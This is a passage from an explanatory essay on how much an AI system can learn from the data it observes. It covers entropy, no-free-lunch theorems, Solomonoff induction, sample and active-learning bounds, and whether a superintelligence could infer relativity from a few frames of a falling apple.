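# Learning from the environment: how much an AI system can gain from what it observes, and what that implies for the speed of AI progress

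## The question and the terms it needs

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system acquires its abilities from data or practice, instead of from instructions that a programmer writes out in full. How far such learning can go depends partly on how much the learner can observe, how much of that it keeps, and how much more it can work out by computing on what it has. Forecasts of AI progress depend on these three quantities. If new ability depends mostly on new observations, a system that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for them. But faster thinking alone could bring large gains in ability if existing observations imply far more than anyone has inferred from them.

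### Two systems and three sources of ability

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it started from random moves and played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost none.

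A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets its ability in nearly the opposite way. It is trained mainly to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of human writing, and without that writing it would have nothing to predict.

Each system's ability could have come from what engineers built in, what the system observed, and what it computed from the two. Silver and colleagues list what they built into AlphaZero: the complete rules of the game, a neural network whose inputs and outputs match the grid of the board, a level of random exploration that depended on the typical number of legal moves, and a maximum game length after which a game counted as a draw. After that, AlphaZero observed nothing from outside, because every position and result in its practice games followed from rules it already had. Almost all of its improvement over random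 play therefore came from computation. The language model's ability came mostly from observation, though engineers chose the design of its network and training is a very large computation.

Whether something counts as "built in" or "observed" depends on when one starts counting what a system learns. A neural network's weights are adjustable numbers that training changes. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) shows that the starting weights can carry assumptions, just as the network's layout does. In its experiments, deriving those weights from earlier learning reduced the differences between networks with different layouts, and sometimes eliminated them. So what one system observes can be built into the next. The starting point matters for people too, because natural selection shaped their capacity to learn before they observed anything.

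*Environmental input* will mean everything that reaches a system from outside after someone has built it: observations, data, rewards, the results of experiments.

### Three readings of "alone"

Could a system become highly capable from environmental input alone? The answer depends on whether "alone" excludes built-in assumptions, human-made data, or further redesign by engineers.

If "alone" means *with no built-in assumptions*, the answer is no. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, the next number is 8 if each term doubles and 7 if the gaps grow by one, and both rules fit the data equally well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the general point that logic by itself forces no relation between the cases a learner has seen and those it has not. Something else has to favour one continuation. For a learner with explicit hypotheses, this is its *prior*, the weights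 it gives them before it sees data. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row. Someone who began by giving it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being two-headed should now think the odds are about even, while someone who began at fifty-fifty should be 99.9% sure it is two-headed.

When the preference is built into an architecture or algorithm, it is usually called *inductive bias*. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) gives the example of a convolution, a network component common in image recognition, which has a built-in assumption that a local pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their fit to the training examples. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts that he also proved that a learner without bias can do no better than memorise. Systems that seem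 to learn "just from the data" need bias too. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the training data alone do not determine how a neural network behaves on new cases, and that the rest is determined by the architecture, the training procedure, the scale of the starting weights and the rule for when to stop, none of which comes from the data.

If "alone" means without human-made data, AlphaZero has already learned chess alone, although people invented the rules. A language model clearly does not learn alone in this sense. How far AlphaZero's case extends beyond games is a separate question, since few parts of life have complete rules.

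The remaining reading is *with no further redesign by engineers*, and the evidence for it is mixed. Silver and colleagues used one algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with the same settings apart from the exploration noise. But the resulting players were not general. Each game needed a separately trained copy, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. It is an open question whether any system could keep widening its own abilities indefinitely without anyone adjusting its training method.

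### Measuring information

The unit of information is the *bit*, which is what a learner gains when it rules out one of two equally likely possibilities. In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an item and the others ask yes-or-no questions. If every question splits the remaining candidates in half, one question can distinguish 2 items, two can distinguish 4, and twenty can distinguish $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. Identifying one item among that many equally likely ones therefore takes 20 bits. A question that splits the candidates unevenly yields less than one bit on average. A player who opens with "Is it the teapot?" will almost certainly hear "no" and eliminate only one item out of about a million.

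Possibilities are seldom equally likely, so Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, needed an average. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the *entropy* of an uncertain outcome as

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possibility. Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to remove the uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, because the usual result is hardly news. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain, and it is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely.

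A learner usually observes one thing in order to find out about another. *Mutual information* measures how much that helps on average. It is the entropy of the thing in question minus the entropy that remains after the observation:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose someone rolls a die out of sight. The six equally likely faces give $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits of uncertainty. Learning that the number is even leaves three possible faces, or $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, so it removes exactly 1 bit. Learning the die's colour removes none. Shannon proved that knowing one quantity never increases the average uncertainty about another, and that it leaves the uncertainty unchanged only when the two are independent.

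All of these quantities are defined for a set of possible outcomes with probabilities attached. For a single object, such as a file, theorists use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of two million fair coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to two million bits, because no program does much better than listing the flips. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use a counting argument to explain that short descriptions are rare because there are far fewer short programs than strings to describe. At most about one string in a thousand has a description ten bits shorter than itself.

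### Three ways to train a system

*Pretraining* is training a model to predict the next piece of text, or of other data, in a large collection. A model that sees "The capital of France is" should learn to give "Paris" a high probability. Shannon did a small version of this by hand. He opened a book at random and wrote down a letter, then turned to another page, read until he met that letter again, and wrote down the letter after it. Repeating this with each new letter produces text that reproduces the frequencies of English letter pairs. Using word pairs instead, he got stretches such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which is nearly grammatical although each word depends only on the one before it. Modern language models predict from thousands of preceding words instead of one, and they learn a compact rule instead of looking each case up.

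In *reinforcement learning* the system tries something and learns how well the attempt went. A standard example is a program that learns to play a video game using only the score. The feedback can contain very little information, as in AlphaZero's training procedure, which gave each practice game a single score of −1, 0 or +1 when it ended.

*Self-play* is training in which the system generates its own opponents or problems, as when one chess program plays both White and Black. AlphaZero combined the two methods. Its opponent improved whenever it did, because both were the same network.

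### Why bits are not ability

We can't infer how much a system can do from the number of bits it took in alone. There are two steps between taking in information and gaining a capability, and at each step information can be lost or turn out not to matter.

The first term is *information received*, the amount of which depends on what the receiver could already predict. A page of 2,000 letters and spaces typically takes up 16,000 bits on a computer's disk, but an alphabet of 27 symbols (26 letters and a space) can carry at most about 4.75 bits per symbol, or 9,500 bits for the page. Shannon estimated that the structure of English, over spans of up to about eight letters, fixes roughly half of what people write, which brings the page below 5,000 bits. A reader who knows the page by heart receives no information from it.

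*Information retained* is what stays in memory, or in a network's weights, after learning. It can be far less than the system received, and retaining more doesn't necessarily mean the system is more skilled. For example, a table of every product of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries and takes up to 140,000 bits at 14 bits per entry. A short multiplication routine takes a fraction of that space and works for numbers of any length.

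*Capability* is how well a system performs a stated range of tasks. A commenter on Phil Goetz's 2009 post *Information theory and FOOM* showed how it differs from a count of bits. Cutting the machine code of a useful program into segments and rearranging them leaves its length unchanged, but the result is very unlikely to do anything useful. The same would be true of a genome. The rearrangement destroys the function without necessarily destroying any information, since anyone who kept a record of the changes could undo them.

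Information theory was never meant to measure function. Warren Weaver, who wrote an introduction to Shannon's theory, warned that information in this sense "must not be confused with meaning". His example, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, is a sender choosing between two messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". The choice carries one bit, whichever message is sent. Finzi and colleagues give a similar example for machine learning, in which the pixels of a set of animal photographs are shuffled at random. The shuffled images have high entropy, but a network trained on them learns nothing it could use elsewhere. They propose a measure called *epiplexity* for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, but caution that even high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular task.

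### Two opposed intuitions

One common intuition is that a finite input limits what any mind can know. Twenty yes/no answers can distinguish at most 1,048,576 cases, however clever the mind using them. A lifetime of observations can distinguish far more, but still a finite number. Another commenter on *Information theory and FOOM* asked whether science might already have extracted most of what its data can yield, in which case an AI working from the same data would be "similarly hobbled".

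The rival intuition is that the cap is too high to matter. Each extra bit doubles the number of cases a learner can tell apart, so a thousand bits, about a short paragraph's worth, could single out one case among roughly $10^{301}$. Goetz's post takes this view to an extreme ("FOOM" is slang for an explosive rise in AI capability). He observed that science seems to get diminishing returns from raw information, whereas evolution got increasing returns, with small, late additions to genomes bringing large gains in intelligence. On this analogy, an AI that drew inferences as efficiently as evolution used genes would find vastly more in existing knowledge than people have. Goetz identified the analogy between genomes and knowledge as the weak point and admitted that he had not done the mathematics behind the growth curves he assumed. His towers of exponentials are therefore better read as an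 expression of the intuition than as an estimate.

The two views are compatible, since a ceiling can exist and still be far away, but they differ over the relevance of information and the computation needed to use it. A thousand bits about dice rolls teach a learner nothing about chemistry. Even relevant bits can be useless to a learner without enough computing power. For example, the product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, so anyone who sees the product has, in Shannon's sense, all the information about them. Yet no one has published a method for recovering primes hundreds of digits long from their product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, and much of the world's encryption relies on that difficulty.

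## How much one observation can tell a learner

Even a learner that has unlimited computing power and overlooks nothing its observations imply can't get more information from an observation than the observation contains. A yes-or-no observation provides at most one bit on average, and redundancy and noise reduce what the learner actually gains.

### The one-bit bound

On average, a learner can't gain more information from an answer than the answer's entropy. This follows from the definition of mutual information. An answer with two possible values has at most 1 bit of entropy, which it reaches when both values are equally likely.

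The same limit applies to hypotheses. Let $p$ be the total probability of the hypotheses that predict "yes", and suppose the rest predict "no". The answer is "yes" with probability $p$, which eliminates the hypotheses holding the other $1-p$ of the probability, and "no" with probability $1-p$, which eliminates those holding $p$. The expected probability eliminated is $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* states the bound in nearly this form.

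A single lucky answer can yield much more information than the average. If $p$ is 0.1, a "yes" eliminates 90% of the probability and yields 3.3 bits, but it comes only one time in ten. A "no" yields only 0.15 bits, so the average is below half a bit. The average for a yes-or-no question cannot exceed 1 bit, however it is worded.

An observation with more possible outcomes can carry more information. The maximum, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. A pixel with 256 brightness levels can carry up to 8 bits, and a picture of a million such pixels up to 8 million. Real pictures carry far less because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike.

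Yudkowsky's story has an example of this redundancy. Stars begin to brighten and dim in a binary pattern, one bit per second, and the second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places. If a receiver correctly expects each bit to have a 25 in 32 chance of matching its counterpart in the previous group, each bit yields 0.76 bits of information, and the whole group yields about 24 bits instead of 32. An exact repeat would yield nothing, and neither would a bit that is statistically independent of what the receiver wants to know. Later processing can't make up the loss, a result known as the data processing inequality. Yudkowsky accepts all these limits but thinks people are nowhere near them. He makes this point by claiming that a superintelligence could infer physics from a falling apple.

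### Noisy answers

Now suppose that each answer has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. A learner who starts at fifty-fifty and hears "yes" should move to 80%, not to certainty. The entropy that remains is

$$H(0.2) = -0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.72$$

so the answer yielded only about 0.28 bits. At that rate, picking out one item among $2^{20}$ with near certainty takes at least about 72 answers on average, even with ideal questions, where noiseless answers would take 20. If answers are wrong half the time, they yield nothing and no number of them will help.

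Repeating a question adds nothing when answers are reliable, but at this error rate a second answer with an independent chance of error adds about 0.18 bits. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013), whose simulations include the same error rate, describes two phases in this kind of learning, in which the learner first searches among the candidates and then asks more questions to test the one it has found.

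### Unseen cases and the no-free-lunch theorem

These calculations assume that the learner already has a prior. Without one, it can conclude nothing about new cases from the cases it has seen, as with the sequence 1, 2, 4. David Wolpert proved a precise version of this in 1996, one of several results known as *no-free-lunch theorems*. As summarised in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), every learner has 50% accuracy on unseen cases when averaged over all possible ways of sorting cases into two classes.

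Four photographs, A to D, are enough to check this by hand. Each has a label, 1 for "cat" and 0 for "no cat", so there are 16 possible labellings. Once a learner finds out that A and B are both labelled 1, four labellings are still possible, one for each combination of labels for C and D. The table shows how many of the two unseen labels each of three learners would get right.

| True labels of C and D | Guesses 1, 1 | Guesses 0, 0 | Guesses 1, 0 |
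|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On average, the learner that expects the pattern to continue does no better than the one that expects it to reverse. Average accuracy is lower when there are more classes. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version in which a learner choosing among ten labels gets nine out of ten unseen cases wrong.

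The theorem depends on giving every labelling equal weight. This is a peculiar prior because it treats the labels as independent coin flips. Under it, almost all labellings of a large collection are patternless, for the same reason that almost all long strings have no short description. So the theorem rules out learning when the labels are random, but in a world with regularities, learning may still be possible and some learners may be better than others.

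Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data look like coin flips. Their method uses a trained classifier to compress labels, and counts the bits needed to describe the classifier as part of the total. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, recording that label takes only 0.15 bits, because likely labels get short codes. For 10,000 yes-or-no labels, a classifier that gives each correct label 90% and takes 3,000 bits to describe brings the total to about 4,500 bits instead of 10,000. The chance that random labels could be compressed that much is less than one in $2^{5000}$. The researchers applied this method to real tables and image collections, and for the images they could reject the coin-flip hypothesis with extremely high confidence.

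They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns even in kinds of data they weren't designed for. Image-recognition networks could learn from tables about airline delays and advertising clicks when the researchers reshaped the tables into pictures. Even untrained language models with random weights assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones.

This evidence makes the theorem a poor argument against general-purpose learners, but it doesn't solve David Hume's problem of induction. The compressible data all come from the past, and expecting future data to be compressible too is the kind of inference that needs justifying.

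### Solomonoff's ideal learner

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to suit any regularity the world might have. His learner, now called *Solomonoff induction*, considers every process that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write the weight of an environment $\nu$ as proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long starts with 1,024 times the weight of one whose shortest program is 20 bits long.

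As each symbol arrives, the learner multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave the symbol, then rescales the weights. It predicts the next symbol by taking a weighted average of the environments' predictions. As an invented example, suppose only two environments still have any weight after 01010101. One alternates forever and has a 10-bit program. The other alternates for eight symbols and then prints only 1s, which takes a 20-bit program. The learner gives a 99.9% probability that the next symbol is 0. If a 1 arrives instead, the first environment's weight falls to zero and the more complicated one gets all the weight.

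Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this learner's errors have a finite total. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $\mu_t$ the true probability that bit $t$ will be a 1, and $\xi_t$ the learner's probability. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

The average includes the true environment with a weight of at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the learner gives any sequence at least that fraction of the probability that the true environment gives it. Its predictions are therefore at most $K(\mu)$ bits worse in total than those of someone who knew the environment from the start. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on the total squared error, because a prediction that misses the true probability by $d$ is at least $2d^2/\ln 2$ bits worse on average.

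For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, the learner's total squared error over an infinite future is at most about 347. If the environment is also deterministic, the learner can be completely undecided about the next bit at most 1,000 times, because each of those occasions gives it one bit of information and 1,000 bits are enough to identify the program. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also puts the number of errors on the order of the environment's complexity.

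The bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur, and an environment can behave simply for a million steps and then change. The constant that depends on the programming language could also be large compared with 1,000 bits, so the choice of language acts as a prior. And the guarantee covers only environments that a program can simulate, possibly with random coin flips. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study sequences in which only some bits follow a rule, as when every second bit repeats the one before it and the rest are arbitrary. Earlier work had shown that the learner's errors on the rule-governed bits converge to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some rules the sum of these errors is still infinite. The sum of their squares is finite, but the bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program.

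No computer can run Solomonoff induction. The learner would have to know what every program will eventually print, but some programs run forever without printing the next symbol, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them. Running more programs for longer improves the estimated weights, but nobody can tell how close the estimates are to the true weights.

A cleverer algorithm cannot match the guarantee either. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is an environment that always outputs the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The environment's program is only slightly longer than the predictor's, so the environment has finite complexity. But the predictor gives the true bit a probability of at most one half at every step, so its total error grows without limit.

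Real learners can therefore only approximate Solomonoff's ideal learner, and Li and Teng show that a small shortfall can matter a great deal. They measure the shortfall as the total number of bits the approximation loses, averaged over environments drawn from the prior. Suppose that loss is a hundredth of a bit, and that some opening stretch of data has a probability of one in $2^{20}$ under the ideal learner's average over environments. After that opening, the approximate learner could replace its next 10,485 predictions with coin-flip guesses and still lose no more than a hundredth of a bit on average, because the opening is so rare under the prior. In an environment that always begins with that opening, it would guess for 10,485 steps in a row.

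The extra error, averaged over the prior, stays proportional to the shortfall. Li and Teng suggest that this gap between average and worst cases helps explain why language models can score well on broad tests and still do badly in rare situations. They are interpreting a theorem and ran no experiment on language models, but their interpretation gives a reason to add training data from rare situations that matter.

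### The sample bound for a finite set of rules

A more practical learner starts from a limited set of candidate rules, $H$. Suppose one of them is perfectly correct, and the learner sees examples drawn at random and keeps any rule that fits them all. How many examples does it need before it can trust that rule? "Trust" takes two numbers to define. The tolerated error rate on new examples is $\varepsilon$, and the tolerated chance of ending up with a rule worse than that is $\delta$. A sufficient number of examples is

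$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

A rule whose error rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ fits one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and fits $m$ of them with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all $m$ examples is below $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

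With $2^{20}$ rules and both tolerances at 0.01, the numerator is 13.86 + 4.61 = 18.47, so the bound is about 1,850 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only 69 examples, whereas halving the tolerated error rate doubles the total. Identifying the correct rule takes only 20 bits, but 1,850 labels could in principle carry 1,850 bits. Most of that capacity goes unused because the learner could already predict the labels of most random examples. Once the surviving rules agree on 95% of cases, 95% of new labels eliminate none of them.

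A learner needs more examples if no rule in the set is perfect. It must then compare measured error rates, which fluctuate by chance, and $2\varepsilon^2$ replaces $\varepsilon$ in the version of the bound that Goldblum and colleagues use. With the same numbers, the learner then needs about 92,000 examples. Their version also allows unequal weights, so that the amount of data needed for a rule depends on the length of its description instead of on the number of other rules in the set. A rule with a 20-bit description needs about as much data as one of $2^{20}$ equally weighted rules, even if the full set is infinite.

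A learner that keeps enlarging its set of rules can lose any guarantee that its performance on the examples will carry over to new cases. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a system that classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial and raises the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its score. A polynomial of high enough degree fits any labelling of the examples, even a random one, so a perfect fit is no evidence about new cases. Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee valid for every data distribution survives self-modification only if the full set of rules the system could reach has limited capacity, a measure of how many different labellings those rules can produce.

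### Choosing what to observe

In the examples so far, the learner has received cases at random, which is called *passive learning*. In *active learning*, the learner chooses which cases to ask about, which can reduce the work of labelling. Zhu (2023) notes in *Interactive Machine Learning* that labelling the ImageNet collection of about 15 million pictures took 48,940 people more than two years.

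In the standard example, a learner has to find an unknown threshold between 0 and 1. Every point below the threshold has the label 0, and every point above it has the label 1. A learner that chooses its points can get the label at 0.5 first, then at the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. Ten labels narrow the interval to 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A learner that takes random points needs on the order of 1,000 labels to get that close, because it has to wait until points happen to fall near the threshold.

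The one-bit bound explains the difference. Each question in the halving search has two equally likely answers, so it yields a full bit. Once a passive learner has narrowed the cut to an interval of width 0.01, only one random point in a hundred falls inside it, so the average label yields at most a hundredth of a bit. More generally, the number of labels needed grows with $1/\varepsilon$ for passive learning but only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for active learning, which is why researchers call the gain exponential.

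The saving may apply only to labels. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* describes a version in which the learner must pick its questions from points it has already collected. It still needs on the order of 1,000 unlabelled points, though it asks for the labels of only ten.

The gain disappears if no question splits the candidates evenly. Lecture notes from the University of Washington contrast thresholds with a needle in a haystack, where each candidate rule labels a single item 1. A "no" then rules out only one candidate, so finding the needle among $n$ items can take $n-1$ questions.

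Intervals on a line have the same problem when they are short. Dasgupta shows that if the points labelled 1 form an interval covering a thousandth of the line, choosing questions hardly helps. But if the interval covers a tenth of the line, about ten random questions should hit it, and two halving searches of at most ten questions each will then find its ends. The hard part is finding one point labelled 1. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) shows that a learner can do exponentially better on intervals if it may also ask for a counterexample to its current guess, which supplies that point.

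Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, report that most sets of rules that interest theorists behave like intervals in the worst case. They measure the difference between thresholds and intervals with a quantity called the *star number*, the largest number of points for which some rule in the set has, for each point, an alternative that changes only that point's label among them. For thresholds it is 2, since only the nearest point on each side of the cut can change by itself. For intervals it has no limit, because if a rule labels every point 0, a tiny interval can change any one of them to 1.

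Noisy labels can also remove the gain from choosing questions. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) gives the example of a world with a single case, whose label is 1 with a probability of either 0.51 or 0.49. The learner has to work out which, and choosing questions doesn't help because there is only one to ask. Each answer yields about 0.0003 bits, so the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers, or about 10,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Learning can also take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers when labels are noiseless, if the learner's set of rules doesn't contain the true one.

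With milder noise, the exponential gain remains for thresholds if the set contains the true rule and the error rate stays below some fixed level under one half. When one answer in five is wrong, locating the cut to within 0.001 takes at least about 36 questions instead of 10, still far fewer than 1,000.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy also avoided the barrier for some sets of rules, including thresholds, by letting the learner decline to answer for a penalty slightly below that of a random guess. In the one-case world, declining at a penalty of 0.49 is as good as knowing the better guess, which is wrong 49% of the time, so the learner needs no labels. Zhu's dissertation extends the idea to neural networks. Hanneke reports in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that choosing questions always helps in the noisy setting, even without the option to decline. The main term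 in the number of labels is multiplied by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available rule, so the benefit is large when that rule is nearly perfect and small when it is barely better than guessing.

In practice the gains have been modest. In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) found that active learning, which means choosing which cases to label, improved results by only 1–4% over choosing at random. Two other techniques for coping with few labels, combined with random choice, improved results by up to 60%. These were data augmentation, which creates altered copies of labelled examples, such as a mirrored photograph with the same label, and semi-supervised learning, which also draws on unlabelled examples. Both rely on assumptions about the structure of the data, such as that a mirrored photograph of a cat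 still shows a cat. Active learning improved results further when added to these techniques, and Werner and colleagues recommend it as a final step to get the last bit of performance from the data.

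## Could a machine infer physics from a falling apple?

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is set on an Earth where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein and the stars begin to flicker. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, by which time observers have recorded 4,194,304 bits. Near-repetitions at regular intervals show that the bits form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell.

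Scientists spend the next ten years on this grid, and two theories survive. In one, the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, an array of cells that all update by one fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Then a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits fit small movements of the objects in the picture and look nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. A third grid, ten years later, provides information about acceleration and leads to a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

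The people in the story stand for an AI, and the senders for its makers. By the story's figures, ten years on Earth are about five thousandths of a second for the senders. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence attached to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He allows that it might favour Newton's theory at that point, with relativity "still a hypothesis under direct consideration".

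The argument has three premises: the laws of physics can be written down briefly, a few frames of video contain many bits, and human scientists learn far less from their data than an ideal reasoner would. If all three hold, a much better reasoner should need much less data. A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed this argument in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), and readers defended parts of the argument in a long discussion in the comments.

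The strength of Yudkowsky's claim depends on what counts as considering a hypothesis. Solomonoff's ideal learner gives some weight to every computable theory before it observes anything, so on the weakest reading it is already considering relativity and seeing the apple adds nothing. titotal takes the passage to make a stronger claim, that three frames would put Newtonian gravity near the top of the machine's list, and that one frame of an apple plus one of a blade of grass would give relativity a decent probability.

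### How short are the laws of physics?

In another essay from 2008, *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky put the size of the laws of physics, written as equations on paper, at "500 bits, or whatever". Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimated that a program simulating a universe from the laws of physics would take about ten pages in all, including one for the equations and constants of particle physics and gravity, one for the meaning of the symbols, and one for the underlying mathematics. That comes to 20,000 characters, or 160,000 bits, and he guessed that the shortest program might be a tenth as long. Even the higher figure is far smaller than the 7.4 million bits in an uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with three 8-bit colour values per pixel.

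But to predict a picture, the learner needs to know, besides the laws, where the camera is, which way it points and how it turns light into numbers. Hutter counts all this as part of the theory. He estimates that specifying a location takes few bits, with 75 to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among eight planets, and 33 for one person among 7 billion. He left random events out of this count. Yudkowsky, who includes every branch of a quantum universe, thinks finding the Earth takes about as many bits as listing the positions of all its atoms.

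One of titotal's commenters argued that these *bridge rules*, which connect the laws to what the camera records, would be far longer than the laws. An ideal learner might then prefer worse physics with simpler bridge rules. Another commenter thought the bridge rules might fit in a megabyte, but nobody had calculated their length. The length matters because a bare list of pixel values is also a hypothesis, and a physical account is better only if the laws, the bridge rules and the leftover noise together take fewer bits. If the bridge rules take a megabyte, or 8 million bits, the list is shorter for a single frame, which takes about 7 million. Three frames take 22 million bits, though ordinary compression would remove much of that as repetition.

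### What three frames fix

titotal grants that the first few frames are very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift more than points near its edge, and some markings vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. A machine could infer from this that a solid object is moving in three dimensions.

Measuring acceleration takes at least three frames, because two positions give a speed and three give a change of speed. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames per second and its 480 rows of pixels cover one metre. A falling apple then moves about 5 pixels farther in each interval than in the one before, which is easy to measure. But any three heights fit some constant acceleration exactly, so testing whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame. Further frames quickly become less useful, and frame 2,001 adds very little to the first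 2,000. Higher resolution doesn't guarantee more information either, since, as titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera records almost nothing with its lens cap on.

Many theories imply a constant downward acceleration. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert a constant force on everything, or objects could simply accelerate unless something stops them. titotal thinks Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, would count against the theory that masses attract each other, because it requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. The spaceship theory is especially hard to rule out, because general relativity implies that no experiment in a small enough room can distinguish a steadily accelerating ship from a planet's gravity.

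A second apple would look like evidence against Newton's law of gravity, since the two apples would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart in empty space would each move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other in ten seconds, less than a millionth of a pixel. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an error in dividing force by mass, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times the force of that attraction. Averaging over many videos might not help, because a second apple could alter the airflow in a way that draws the two together.

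The inverse-square law can't be inferred from the falling apple either. Gravity weakens by about three parts in ten million over a metre of height, which would change the 5-pixel measurement by less than two millionths of a pixel. Relativity changes the predicted acceleration at the Earth's surface by less than a billionth. Astronomers found the differences between Newton and Einstein in Mercury's orbit, which turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and in starlight that grazes the Sun, which is deflected by 1.75 arcseconds. One pixel of a webcam with a 60-degree field of view covers about 340 arcseconds.

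If two theories predict the same pixels, the frames can't change the ratio of their probabilities, so any preference between them comes from the prior. Suppose relativity takes 100 bits more to state than Newton's theory. Under Solomonoff's prior, it starts out $2^{100}$ times less probable, and that ratio is the same after the third frame. If relativity takes 100 bits fewer, it starts out $2^{100}$ times more probable, and the frames don't change that ratio either.

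### What the camera and the file format add

Several commenters thought the light on the apple offered better clues than its fall. Shadows, highlights and water droplets depend on optics, and the laws of electromagnetism lead to relativity. titotal replied that a webcam measures only how much light passes through its red, green and blue filters. Three values per pixel are too few to reconstruct a spectrum, and the machine isn't told what the filters are.

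It must also work out that the file is a picture. This is feasible for raw data, because neighbouring rows look alike and so the numbers nearly repeat once per row, as they do in the story. Science News' *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* describes a mathematical method that could recover how many dimensions an unexplained string of bits has, and their sizes. Its example is the 1,679-bit drawing that the Arecibo radio telescope sent into space in 1974. Since 1,679 is 23 × 73 and both are prime, the bits can only form a rectangle of 23 by 73. But most video files are compressed, and compression removes the repetitions that would reveal the layout. Even if the layout were known, the numbers might stand for brightness, loudness or temperature.

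Near the end of the post, titotal revealed that its pictures of an apple and of grass were computer graphics, made with code that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that confidently inferred relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were made. One reply was that somebody must have made the pictures, and most conceivable laws of physics would never give rise to such a person. That may be true, but to use it the machine would have to work out which possible universes contain people who make such pictures.

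### Short theories and fast theories

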